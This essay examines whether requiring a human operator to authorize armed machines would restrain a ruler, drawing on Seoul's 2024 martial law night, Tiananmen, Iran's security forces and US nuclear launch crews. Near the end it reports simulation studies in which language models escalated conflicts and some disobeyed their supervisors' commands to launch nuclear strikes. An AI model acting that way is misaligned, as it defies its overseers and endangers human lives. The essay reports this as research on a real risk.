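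Prosecutors disagreed about whether to charge a soldier who obeyed and then stopped. Cho Eun-suk, the special prosecutor who first investigated the insurrection, did not charge Colonel Cho. He reasoned that the colonel had quickly undone the unlawful situation he helped create and had contributed decisively to the early end of martial law. In *서강대교 넘지 말라” 조성현도 기소… 종합특검 ‘성과 내기’ 논란* (Ha, 2026), an official from that investigation says that charging soldiers for failing to refuse is a judgment made in hindsight. Lawyers also worry that officers who cooperated may now withdraw their testimony. Kwon's decision to charge the colonel gives other officers a stronger reason to refuse at once, but less reason to call troops back after sending them.

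### The same night with one operator

Suppose that Yoon had owned machines able to clear a building, and that the law required one operator to authorize them.

With a single operator, the chain of command would have shrunk to one call. In reality, Yoon's order to remove the lawmakers went through generals and a brigade commander or colonel before it reached the soldiers at the doors, and it slowed down on the way. The generals did little to slow it. Kwak and Lee Jin-woo passed it on, and Yeo sent his arrest teams. Prosecutors have accused Yeo of keeping generals who opposed martial law from promotion, and pressed him in court about a "blacklist", Financial News reported; he refused to answer. If the accusation is true, generals were being screened for the top ranks, where there are few posts to fill, while the hesitation came from colonels and soldiers. A ruler choosing one operator would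 also be filling a single post, and could screen candidates as carefully as for a general.

An operator with Cho's temperament might not have helped either. Cho first replied that he understood the order, and his doubts came a minute later. That was soon enough over the telephone, but if machines had been waiting at the door, his first answer might have counted as authorization. A defender of the mandate can reply that Cho was only acknowledging a superior's order, whereas an operator would have to explicitly approve the removal of lawmakers and could not treat it as a drill. An explicit request may be easier to refuse, and a sole operator's firm refusal would have stopped the whole operation, while Cho's affected only his own soldiers.

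Even a short delay would have been valuable. Yoon was demanding the lawmakers' removal by 12:32, and they voted about half an hour later. If each request took ten minutes, as in the earlier model, he would have had time to ask three people. If 95% of eligible operators would refuse such an order, his chance of finding a willing one would have been about 14%. If half would refuse, it would have been about 88%. But he had made up his mind on December 1, so he had two days to find someone beforehand.

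The crowd would still have been a physical obstacle, especially if the machines had orders not to injure anyone. But it could not have shamed anyone unless the operator was watching and cared. The planning might have been better, because Kim Yong-hyun could have fully briefed one trusted person and would have had less reason to speak in hints.

The Assembly could still have voted under the constitution if enough lawmakers had reached the chamber before the machines did, but the effect of that vote is less certain. A resolution gets soldiers out of a building only if people with weapons treat it as binding. If the prosecutors are right about Cho, he did so when he turned his troops back after the vote. With one operator, the Assembly would have depended on persuading a single person, whom Yoon might have chosen.

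The courts would have remained too, but they could try Yoon only because he had lost.

Yoon also gave an order that relied on drones. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reported that in December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law. The operation went ahead, presumably with far fewer people than the 1,191 soldiers of December 3, and the people involved faced no crowd. But sending drones over a hostile border looks like ordinary military work, so the operation is weak evidence about whether the same people would have acted against their own parliament.

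### What other countries add

The best-known estimates of how much the behavior of security forces matters to protest movements come from Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that defections by the security forces made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

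That figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds, because a campaign with an even chance of success cannot become 46 times more likely to succeed. As an odds ratio, it means defections would raise a 20% chance of success to about 92%. An estimate this large usually means that few campaigns in the data broke the pattern, so reclassifying a handful of them could change the estimate a lot.

Sharon Nepstad's *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011) compares a successful and a failed uprising against each of three types of regime, pairing East Germany with China, Chile with Panama, and the Philippines with Kenya. She finds that defection by the security forces distinguished the successes from the failures more than any other factor. The pairing holds the type of regime roughly constant, but with only six cases, other differences between the countries may also have affected the outcomes. Zoltan Barany's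 *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) studies Iran, Burma, China, Eastern Europe and the Arab uprisings of 2011. He concludes that a revolution can hardly succeed if the army is determined to stop it, and attributes the army's choice to its cohesion and its relations with the state and society.

All this work faces the problem of reverse causation. Soldiers have good reason to abandon a government that is about to fall, so defections may result from a campaign's success as well as cause it. Large crowds could also produce both defections and success. Either way, the 46 would overstate the effect of defection by itself. Barany's approach partly avoids the problem, because an army's cohesion and its ties to society were mostly in place before the protests began. Timing also helps separate cause from effect, and events in Seoul within a single half hour give evidence for both directions.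 The soldiers' passivity at the Assembly came before the vote and, according to the Constitutional Court, helped make it possible. Cho gave his order at the bridge after the vote and, according to prosecutors, because of it.

A data set that records only large-scale defections would probably count none in Seoul, where no unit changed sides and most soldiers went where their commanders sent them. If enforcers often hinder orders by carrying them out slowly, as they did there, the cross-national studies underestimate how much enforcers contribute. But the studies overestimate it if defections mostly happen after a ruler has already lost, and a ruler who replaced soldiers with one operator would then remove less of a check than the studies' estimates imply.

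## Beijing and Iran: replacing enforcers who refuse

President Yoon had one night and had to work with the officers already in place. China's leaders in 1989 had two weeks between their first attempt to send troops into Beijing, which crowds blocked, and their second. They used the time to isolate a general, re-indoctrinate wavering soldiers and bring in armies from other regions. Iran's rulers, who came to power in 1979 when the army stepped aside, spent decades building other forces so that they would not fall if the army stepped aside again.

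### A general who would not lead

In April 1989, protesters in Beijing and other Chinese cities began calling for free expression, democratic reform and an end to corruption. On May 17 Deng Xiaoping, the country's paramount leader, decided to impose martial law. The next afternoon the army summoned Major General Xu Qinxian from a Beijing hospital, where he was receiving treatment for kidney stones. Xu commanded the elite 38th Group Army, stationed about 90 miles south of the capital.

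For decades, historians knew what Xu Qinxian did next mainly from rumor and a few interviews. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), six hours of footage from his secret court-martial, filmed on March 17, 1990, leaked in November 2025. The transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) shows how a very high-ranking enforcer refused.

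Xu's superiors wanted 15,000 of his troops in Beijing by May 20, with 200 to 300 armored vehicles and live ammunition. Xu asked what the "other weapons" in the order were, and they told him heavy machine guns. He objected that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. He said the police could supply any force needed, and that if the leadership insisted on using a field army, it should keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. In a war the battle lines are clear, he told the court, but in Beijing soldiers would have to act among ordinary people, with good and bad people mixed together. When his superiors insisted that the order go through him as commander, he replied that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

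Xu then telephoned Wang Fuyi, the 38th's political commissar (the Communist Party's senior officer in the unit), and passed on the order. According to Wang, Xu added that he could not command the operation and that others should decide who would. Xu told the judge that the unit ought to carry out the order resolutely, but "as an individual, I was unwilling to participate".

Xu's refusal lasted about a day. The historian Torigian (2026) writes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, stripped him of his command that same night. Xu's fellow officers did not yet know this, and the next day they persuaded him to lead the troops after all. He started giving instructions. He reportedly received a five-year sentence, and he died in 2021.

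Xu described himself more boldly in later years. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) reports that he told the historian Yang Jisheng, "I'd rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history." In court he had denied some of what witnesses attributed to him, including a remark that such an order should come from the state and not from the Party. He had reason to play down his defiance as a defendant and may have exaggerated it in retirement. But in his account in court, as in the prosecutors', he declined to lead and relayed the order.

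Xu could also cite a 1980 Party document that told members who disagreed with a decision to carry it out anyway, except in extremely urgent situations where doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. Torigian thinks Xu's conduct fitted the spirit of that rule in some ways, and events soon supported Xu's forecast. The exception did not help him, because the leaders who had given the order also controlled the court that judged him. A law protecting operators who refuse would have the same weakness if the ruler could appoint the judges.

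### Why the order went through anyway

Xu removed only himself from the operation. His lawyer centered the defense on this, distinguishing "passive non-execution" from obstructing the troops or inciting them to rebel. Colonel Cho in Seoul testified that he withheld an order from his men, so for a while it went no further. Xu commanded far more soldiers, but because he relayed the order, they set out for Beijing on May 20 under other officers.

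Crowds stopped them. Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier, told Jacobs and Buckley that his convoy of 10,000 men sat for three days on Chang'an Avenue, the city's main east–west road. Students and residents brought the soldiers food, walked them to the toilets and argued with them on the way. The commanders began to doubt their troops' loyalty and pulled them out. Up to that point, Beijing was a standard example of a population winning over an army.

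The soldiers spent roughly the next ten days in camps on the outskirts, studying Deng's speeches and being told that a small subversive minority had organized the protests. As late as May 31, a senior general complained that some still had doubts. On June 3, their orders were to retake the square by the next morning "at any cost".

By then the leadership had plenty of substitutes. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests, worked out which units came by decoding unit numbers in official propaganda. His list, in *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’* (Wu 2017), covers 14 of the army's 24 group armies, drawn from four military regions, as well as airborne troops, Beijing's garrison and armed police. He counts more than 200,000 troops. Jacobs and Buckley give a range of 180,000 to 250,000 and report that Xu's stand was one reason the Party's elders called up so many.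 His refusal therefore made the operation larger and more expensive, but it also prompted the elders to make sure no other single commander could stop it.

The leaders also made it hard for one refusal to encourage another. A former Party researcher told Jacobs and Buckley that they disconnected many of the "red phones" senior officials used to talk to one another. Seven retired generals signed a petition against using the army on the people, but copies circulated with no clear origin, and few readers could tell whether it was real. Officers of the 38th had to assemble, condemn their former commander and pledge obedience.

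Rumors got out regardless, and some had the opposite effect to the one in Granovetter's model. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the 39th Group Army, heard that the 38th might have mutinied. Instead of wanting to join in, he picked up a rifle and extra ammunition because he feared his unit would have to fight the 38th.

Several other officers held back without saying so. Li's division commander, Xu Feng, kept his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended that the radio had failed. Wu described more cases in a China Change interview about his research, *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre* (2016). The two leaders of the 28th Group Army resisted passively. In the 1st Tank Division, the commander and political commissar were with three of the five regiments when they met crowds. They declined to drive through them and reached the square only on June 5. The chief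 of staff pressed on with the other two regiments, and his tanks were the first to arrive. Three of those tanks took part in the attack at Liubukou, an intersection near the square, where Wu saw tanks crush 11 students.

Most of that division failed to carry out its orders that night, but the operation still succeeded. Clearing the square needed only a small part of the force the leadership had sent. In the earlier model, a large force is a weak check under these conditions. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records, highlights an American report from the time warning that "reluctance" does not always mean "disobedience".

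Afterward the army moved the leaders of the 28th to lesser posts outside the combat forces and discharged Xu Feng. Wu later found the chief of staff commanding another tank division, and his book lists many other people the army promoted for their part in the crackdown. An army that promotes and demotes in this way has more people willing to carry out the next order.

Torigian gives a further reason so few officers went as far as Xu. Many in the army and the Party wanted to avoid violence, but they had built their lives around the Party and saw Deng as its natural leader. Even Zhao Ziyang, the Party's general secretary, who refused to enforce martial law, accepted that Deng's decision was legitimate. An officer who accepts a leader's legitimacy in this way can think an order disastrous and still feel he has no right to stop it.

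Beijing also supports one argument for human authorization. The leaders approved live fire around 9:30 or 10 p.m. on June 3, Wu told Jacobs and Buckley, but the order was passed down by word of mouth and did not specify whether to shoot into the air or into the crowd. A man riding with the 38th recalled frightened, furious soldiers firing after civilians had thrown bricks at them and attacked their vehicles. "No one said to shoot," he said. Estimates of the civilians killed run from the hundreds to more than 1,000. If a machine had needed an operator's approval for each burst, someone would have had to decide to fire into the crowd, and that person would have been identifiable.

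### Iran: from a neutral army to a second one

Iran's monarchy fell when the army stopped defending it. Protests against Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi grew through 1978 while conscripts deserted, and he left the country on January 16, 1979. In the second week of February, air force technicians who supported Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, fought the shah's Imperial Guard at a base in eastern Tehran, and weapons spread through the city. On February 11 the senior generals declared the armed forces neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks, and the shah's last government fell the same day.

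The generals' declaration confirmed a collapse that was already under way, so it is weaker evidence of their power than it looks. But Khomeini's followers had seen an army of several hundred thousand men fail to save the ruler who built it, and they inherited what was left of it. They executed some of its generals, purged many other officers (about 12,000 people by a common estimate before Iraq invaded in September 1980), and built a second army.

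Khomeini founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in the spring of 1979. That November he called for a mass volunteer militia, the Basij, which later came under the Guards' command. The new constitution made the regular army responsible for the country's independence and territory, and the Guards responsible for protecting the revolution and its achievements. The Guards acquired their own ground, naval and air forces and intelligence service. Their commander answers to the supreme leader, Iran's highest religious and political authority, and the regular army's generals cannot give the Guards orders. Clerics who represent the leader work alongside the commanders and monitor their political reliability.

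Saeid Golkar's *Captive Society* (2015) describes how the Basij recruits early, through branches in mosques, schools, universities and workplaces. Members who attend its religious, political and military courses can rise from ordinary to active membership, and a smaller core goes on to paid service. The rewards include easier university admission, shorter military service, loans and a better chance of a government job. The state sees how recruits behave for years before it arms them. The Guards offer their officers more because the corps controls large businesses, including the construction group Khatam al-Anbiya. If the Islamic Republic fell, those officers could lose their income and status and perhaps face trial, which ties them to the regime in the way Dragu and Gieczewski's model describes.

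Selection was not perfect. The Guards also take conscripts. When riots broke out in Qazvin in August 1994, local Guard commanders reportedly refused to act against the crowd, and the government sent in other units. Later leaders put more effort into preparing the Guards and the Basij for unrest, and from 2007 a new Guard commander, Mohammad Ali Jafari, reorganized the corps around domestic threats.

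The effects appeared in four crackdowns. In June 2009 hundreds of thousands of people in Tehran protested against the official result of a presidential election. Police, Guards and Basij members on motorcycles beat protesters and sometimes shot them. Officials acknowledged about 36 deaths, and the opposition listed 72.

In November 2019 a sudden rise in fuel prices set off protests across Iran. Security forces fired on protesters within hours, and the government cut off the internet. The interior minister suggested that up to about 225 people had died. Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths. Reuters reported about 1,500, citing three Interior Ministry officials.

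Iran's 2022 protests began after Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died in morality police custody, and they lasted for months. A state security body put the death toll at about 200, and a Revolutionary Guard general put it at more than 300. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, counted 551 protesters killed.

The crackdown of January 2026 was far deadlier. In late December, shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting over the collapse of the currency, and the protests spread quickly. The Guards, the Basij and the police did most of the killing on January 8 and 9, again behind an internet blackout. The government reported 3,117 dead, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a US-based group, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still examining more than 11,000 other cases. Its count is the best-supported minimum because it checks cases one by one. *Time* magazine,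 citing two senior officials in Iran's Health Ministry, reported that as many as 30,000 people could have died in those two days. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London, put the number above 36,000. The highest figures depend on anonymous officials and leaked documents that outsiders could not check during the blackout.

Nobody has reliably reported a whole unit changing sides in any of the four. That does not prove that careful selection kept the forces together, because individuals may have refused in secret, and frightened men can obey without being loyal. The state also mostly kept the regular army, whose conscripts are most like the crowd, away from the protesters, so nobody knows what those soldiers would have done. Keeping them away was itself a form of selection, and it was possible because the leadership had another force to send.

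### What coup-proofing buys and what it costs

Political scientists call these methods coup-proofing, the steps a regime takes to prevent its own military from overthrowing it. James Quinlivan described the standard set in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there gave sensitive posts to people bound to them by family, ethnicity or religion. They set up armed forces parallel to the regular army and several security agencies that watched everybody, including one another. They also spent enough money to keep all these forces and agencies content. The parallel force can be much smaller than the army because it mainly has to hold the capital against a sudden attack.

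Coup-proofing protects a ruler against plots by his officers, but the same tools can also help him get men to fire on a crowd. A parallel force, for example, can shoot protesters when the army won't. Iran built its parallel force mainly on religious and political commitment.

Erica De Bruin tested whether rival forces prevent coups in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), using data on security forces in more than a hundred countries over half a century. She found that rival forces make coup attempts more likely to fail but do not seem to make them less frequent. Creating a new rival force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, presumably because officers could see the threat to their position and still had time to act. In *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016), Kristen Harkness found a similar danger in ethnic stacking, in which rulers fill an army with members of their own ethnic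 group. African leaders who began stacking an army, or who tried to undo a predecessor's stacking, provoked coups by the officers who stood to lose their places.

Stacking also divides an army. Theodore McLauchlin argued in 2010 that ethnic favoritism keeps the favored group loyal to the regime but gives everyone else a reason to leave when a rebellion starts. Syria followed this pattern in 2011. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, most of them from the Sunni majority, while units dominated by President Assad's fellow Alawis kept fighting. In late 2024 the loyal core gave way too, as rebels overran the country in less than two weeks and much of the exhausted, badly paid army went home.

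Guarding against coups also makes a ruler's forces less competent. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt found in 2011 that heavily coup-proofed armies did worse in wars between states, measured by the losses they inflicted compared with the losses they took. Caitlin Talmadge explains why in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). A ruler who fears his officers promotes them for loyalty, limits their training and stops them from talking to one another, so they cannot coordinate a battle. When Saddam Hussein relaxed these controls in part of his army late in the war with Iran, those units fought much better. Sheena Greitens found a related problem in domestic security agencies in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016). Agencies that are split up and recruited from a narrow group know less about the population, so they tend to use more violence.

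Favored forces can also gain political power of their own. In July 1999, during student protests in Tehran, 24 Guard commanders wrote to Mohammad Khatami, the reformist president, warning him that their patience was running out. This was the threat Svolik describes, and it came from people the state had selected for loyalty, although they directed it at the elected president and not the supreme leader. Iran has also had to pay for two armies that duplicate each other's work and compete for money, and their rivalry hurt both during the war with Iraq.

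### Selecting hundreds of people

Iran took decades to build a large force that would reliably shoot protesters. China could draw on a force the Party had shaped over many years, but it still needed two weeks, armies from across the country and a great deal of luck with wavering units. Both processes were visible to anyone, and De Bruin's findings suggest that regular army officers who see a rival force growing may move against the ruler before that force is ready.

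A ruler whose machines need only a few hundred operators avoids much of this. He can find that many loyalists among his party workers, bodyguards and relatives without excluding any ethnic group from the army. Governments already choose nuclear launch crews by screening people who work for them. An extra $200,000 a year for each of 300 operators would cost $60 million, while the same bonus for 100,000 guards would cost $20 billion. The operators also need no barracks across the country, no construction company and no youth branches in the schools.

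Replacing enforcers with machines would still be partly visible. Thousands of armed machines are hard to hide, and legislators would have to fund them. Officers who expect the machines to replace them have the same motive to act early as officers who see a rival guard. But an outsider cannot easily tell from a machine who will operate it, and a ruler could appoint his own operators long after everybody had accepted the purchase as ordinary.

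Defenders of human-in-the-loop mandates can reply that the ability of soldiers and police to refuse had already failed to protect protesters in Beijing and Tehran. In January 2026, Iranian protesters faced tens of thousands of armed men whom the state had spent years selecting, and the state's need for so many men to obey did not protect them. On this view, a single operator could hardly have been a worse check, so replacing already selected enforcers with a few selected operators takes away little.

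This reply is right about Iran as it was in 2026, but it applies less to countries where nobody has yet selected enforcers for loyalty. The Iranian state had to fund a second army and share money and influence with it, and in each crackdown it still risked some units failing, as in Qazvin. A leader elected for a few years in a democracy has neither the time nor the money to build such a force, and his officers would notice if he tried. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term. Yoon could not have built a force like the Revolutionary Guard in that time, but he could have found one operator willing to obey.

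## Nuclear launch crews: the oldest human-authorization rule

The US Air Force has kept Minuteman nuclear missiles on alert in silos since the early 1960s. To launch one, officers in underground bunkers must read an order, check its codes and turn keys. This is the longest-running system in which law and procedure put people between a leader's order and a machine.

Only the president can authorize a launch, but the crews are more like the operator under a domestic mandate than the president is, because a leader gives them an order and the weapon does not launch until they comply.

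### From the president to the crew

Bruce Blair, who told the National Park Service about being on alert in a Montana launch control center in 1973, later became a leading researcher on how the United States controls its nuclear weapons. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) traces a launch order from the White House to the silo. The president first holds a conference call with his advisers, and may take advice from all of them or none. He needs nobody's consent, and the defense secretary does not have to confirm his order. Once the president chooses an option, officers in the Pentagon's war room ask him for a code from a card known as the "biscuit". If the code is right, they send an order straight to the crews. The order contains the war plan, the starting time, a code that unlocks the weapons, and a code that the crews compare with one in their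 safe.

If the codes match, the crews assume that the president sent the order. Blair points out that a match doesn't prove this, because the Pentagon war room and its alternates hold all the codes in the order. The crews can finish their checklist in just over a minute, and as many as 400 missiles could launch within five minutes of the president's decision.

The checklist does not cover the reasons for the attack. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* finds the same gap at every level. There are procedures to verify that an order is the president's, but few rules for certifying that the attack is justified.

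### Two keys, two crews

The Air Force's two-person rule is meant to stop any one person from launching a nuclear weapon by accident or malice. A Minuteman squadron has fifty silos and five launch control centers, each with a crew of two. As Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an official Air Force article, both crew members must turn a key and three switches together to send a "launch vote", and a missile launches only after two crews vote. A crew can send its vote to any missile in its squadron, according to Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*.

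Four people therefore have to cooperate, and this multi-person authorization protects fairly well against a rogue crew. It has not been completely secure, however. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Blair, as a crewman, worked out how to launch more than a hundred missiles without authorization.

The same arrangement gives a refusing crew very little power. Any two of the five crews are enough to launch, so a launch can go ahead even if the other three refuse. Wiese adds that several centers can override one that tries to block an authorized launch, and that an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if all the crews on the ground are compromised.

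In the earlier model, an order that needs the consent of four particular officers, each refusing independently with probability q = 0.2, goes ahead 41% of the time. If any two of five crews are enough, it goes ahead about 94% of the time. At q = 0.35, the figures are 18% and 70%. The president can also send the order to more than one squadron. If it went to all nine Minuteman squadrons, at least one would launch about 98% of the time, even if half of all launch officers would refuse.

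### Where officials expect a refusal to happen

At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2017, senators worried about President Trump's temperament asked three former officials and scholars what would happen if a president ordered an unjustified strike (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, testified that the military must refuse an illegal order and that he would have done so. If he had doubts, he would have said that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler replied that he did not know exactly.

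Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said that if the commander refused a launch order, the president would probably tell the defense secretary to order the commander to comply. If that failed, the president would have to replace one of the two. McKeon thought this would be a constitutional crisis, and that prospect is some deterrent. But replacing officials would also let a president keep asking people at the top of the chain of command until one agreed.

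None of the witnesses wanted the check to rest with the crews. McKeon said that the system is designed so that a 23-year-old officer in a launch control center does not have to make such a grave decision. Senator Marco Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disagreed with. This position is reasonable, because a lieutenant underground does not know what the radars show or what the president's advisers have told him, and voters chose the president knowing that he would hold this power.

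Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave a reassuring account of how the senior check would work. If the military wakes the president to report incoming missiles, he decides alone within minutes, and the system will carry out his decision. But if an angry president wakes the military, he needs the cooperation of many people, who will ask why. Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, likewise rejects the idea that an intimidated military would do nothing to stop an unstable president.

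Blair was not convinced. The Pentagon would normally send the launch order to the crews and the generals at the same time, so a general who objected on receiving it would be too late to stop the launch. He could object during the conference before the order, but only if he was on the call. Blair reports that in exercises and real missile alerts over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers, and sometimes none of them joined. Feaver describes what officials would probably do, while Blair describes what the protocol allows, and a determined president could exploit the difference. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) still called the president's authority "unfettered".

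Legal review does not close the gap, because much of it happens before there is an order. Kehler said that lawyers settle legal questions about the prepared strike options before they enter the "playbook". A president who picks one is choosing an option that lawyers have already approved, at least for certain circumstances. Reformers have mostly tried to require the consent of other top officials. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* (2018), for example, describes a proposal to require the agreement of the vice president and the Speaker of the House.

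### Choosing and training people who will turn the key

The Air Force screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, which assesses their mental, physical and personal fitness. Wiese writes that the program weeds out people who might launch without an order and also people "who would be less likely to turn keys when ordered". The second purpose is selection in the sense used earlier, though for obedience to the office of president rather than loyalty to one man. A democracy built this program, and any government that regards refusal as a malfunction has a reason to screen the operators of other machines in a similar way.

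Training works toward the same end. Trainees went through 25 to 30 simulator sessions, some of which ended with the launch of a whole squadron of missiles, according to University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). Crews on active duty returned to the simulator once or twice a month and were scored by evaluators, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports on an annual test at a Montana base in which crews turned their keys and the silo's 110-ton door opened, while the missile stayed in safe mode. Crews need this practice so that they can handle nuclear weapons without confusion. But an officer who one day receives a real order will already have carried out dozens of practice ones, and very little about the real one will make him stop and think.

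In 1973, during President Nixon's Watergate scandal, Major Harold Hering was training as a launch officer after flying rescue helicopters in Vietnam. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* recounts that he asked his instructor after class one day how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that some kind of checks and balances stopped one man from launching on a whim.

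The Air Force pulled Hering out of training for asking a question about a hypothetical order, although he had never refused an order. He told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to obey only lawful orders, so he had to be able to tell whether an order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". He answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He appealed for two years, lost, left the service and became a long-haul truck driver.

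Nixon's defense secretary, James Schlesinger, seems to have shared the worry. He reportedly told the military to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the president. Unlike Hering, he was senior enough to act on his doubts, although Blair thinks the instruction's legal basis was dubious.

The U.S. Claims Court (1989) described a similar case. The Air Force assigned Captain Larry Tilley to missile duty although he had not volunteered. During training in January 1981, he expressed a moral objection to using nuclear weapons offensively. After learning at a briefing that an unprovoked first strike would be against US policy, he said he could turn the key. The Air Force disqualified him anyway, claiming that he would insist on knowing the circumstances of a launch, and discharged him that November. The court found no such demand in the reports of his interviews.

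The judge ruled that the discharge was unlawful. Air Force regulations required officers to disclose their doubts and barred the service from punishing them merely for being disqualified. He reasoned that without that protection, no officer who wanted to stay in the service would admit to moral qualms. But he also wrote that there was "no room in a missile silo" for hesitation, and he left the choice of launch officers to the military. A law modeled on this ruling would protect the career of an operator who objects, but it would do almost nothing for the people the machine is aimed at, because the government could replace that operator with somebody who doesn't object.

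An Air Force official said the service discharged 49 missile officers on moral grounds in fiscal years 1979 through 1985, about seven a year. That figure cannot show how many crew members would refuse a real order. It leaves out anyone the Air Force reassigned and anyone who kept quiet, and one of Tilley's former supervisors testified that moral concerns were common among trainees. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so no Minuteman crew has ever had to decide whether to obey such an order.

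### What Stanislav Petrov did

Supporters of human control often cite Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov of the Soviet Air Defense Forces. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983, when the satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. His job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also distrusted the system, which was new. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds apparently caused the false alarm.

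Petrov doubted a machine's warning, but he did not refuse an order, because nobody had ordered him to fire and he controlled no missiles. His report kept the false warning from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to react, though nobody can know what they would have done.

This is good evidence for keeping people in warning systems, because Petrov knew how the equipment could go wrong and used information that did not come from the satellites. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) uses his story to warn against complacency. According to the article, Petrov had up to half an hour, while automated systems now act in milliseconds, and people who supervise machines for long periods become bored and inattentive. It also expresses doubt that a person in his position today would have the power to override the system.

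Petrov's case is much weaker evidence that an operator will resist a ruler. Soviet leaders did not want to start a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by reflected sunlight, so Petrov did what they would have wanted had they known the facts. An operator who refuses to fire on a crowd defies a leader who knows the facts and still wants him to fire.

### Promises to keep humans in nuclear decisions

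Feaver told the Senate committee that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of strategic leaders had considered the idea foolhardy. Several governments have since promised not to let AI replace people in decisions about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon policy statement, committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

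Congress followed in December 2024 with *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act, which declares a US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position Biden and China had taken. A Senate bill, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would go further and prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon.

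These commitments address a real danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models played national leaders or military decision-makers. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tested tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 experiment, some of twelve newer models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. These were simulations, and the models are no longer current. But requiring people to turn the keys would stop a model that behaved this way, and it gives people a chance to notice a forged order.

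Such a requirement does not restrain a president who wants to launch. Section 1638 requires human action "in execution of" his decision, but no one has to agree with it. The campaign group Encode, which helped develop the provision, said in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". That is true, but the human is the president. Senator Tom Udall observed at the 2017 hearing that the president is also the only person in the nuclear chain of command exempt from the two-person rule. Even as a defense against machines, the section is only a statement of policy, with no penalty for violating it.

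### What carries over to force at home

If a legislature copied the nuclear system for armed police robots, operators would check that each order came from the proper authority and then approve it. This would stop hackers, malfunctioning software and rogue officers, but not a president who ordered the robots to clear a parliament, because his order would be genuine. President Yoon's orders in December 2024 were genuine too, so operators following this rule would have approved them.

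The comparison also has limits, some of which favor the mandate. Nuclear planners have a particular reason to train hesitation out of their crews. Missiles fired from the other side of the world can arrive in 30 minutes, and an enemy who expected American crews to argue might be tempted to strike first. A police operator can take an hour to consult a lawyer without making the country less safe from attack. A legislature could therefore give him the right to ask Hering's question without creating the danger that worried Senator Rubio. Police commanders would probably object that some emergencies, such as a gunman in a school, leave no time either, but a law could treat those cases separately.

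A nuclear launch would also happen once, in secret, and nobody could appeal it. Domestic repression usually takes many acts over weeks or months, and the public can see much of it. An operator who approved the first shooting may refuse the second after seeing the victims on the news or talking to his family. Lawyers can go to court between one operation and the next. The public could also learn fairly quickly whether police operators ever refused, whereas the Air Force can only guess from interviews and drills who would turn a key.

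The ruler would learn it too, and could use the first, smaller operations to sort his operators, as in the earlier example of evictions and beatings. Repeated, public use of force probably favors the check early on, while courts and newspapers still work, and favors the ruler later.

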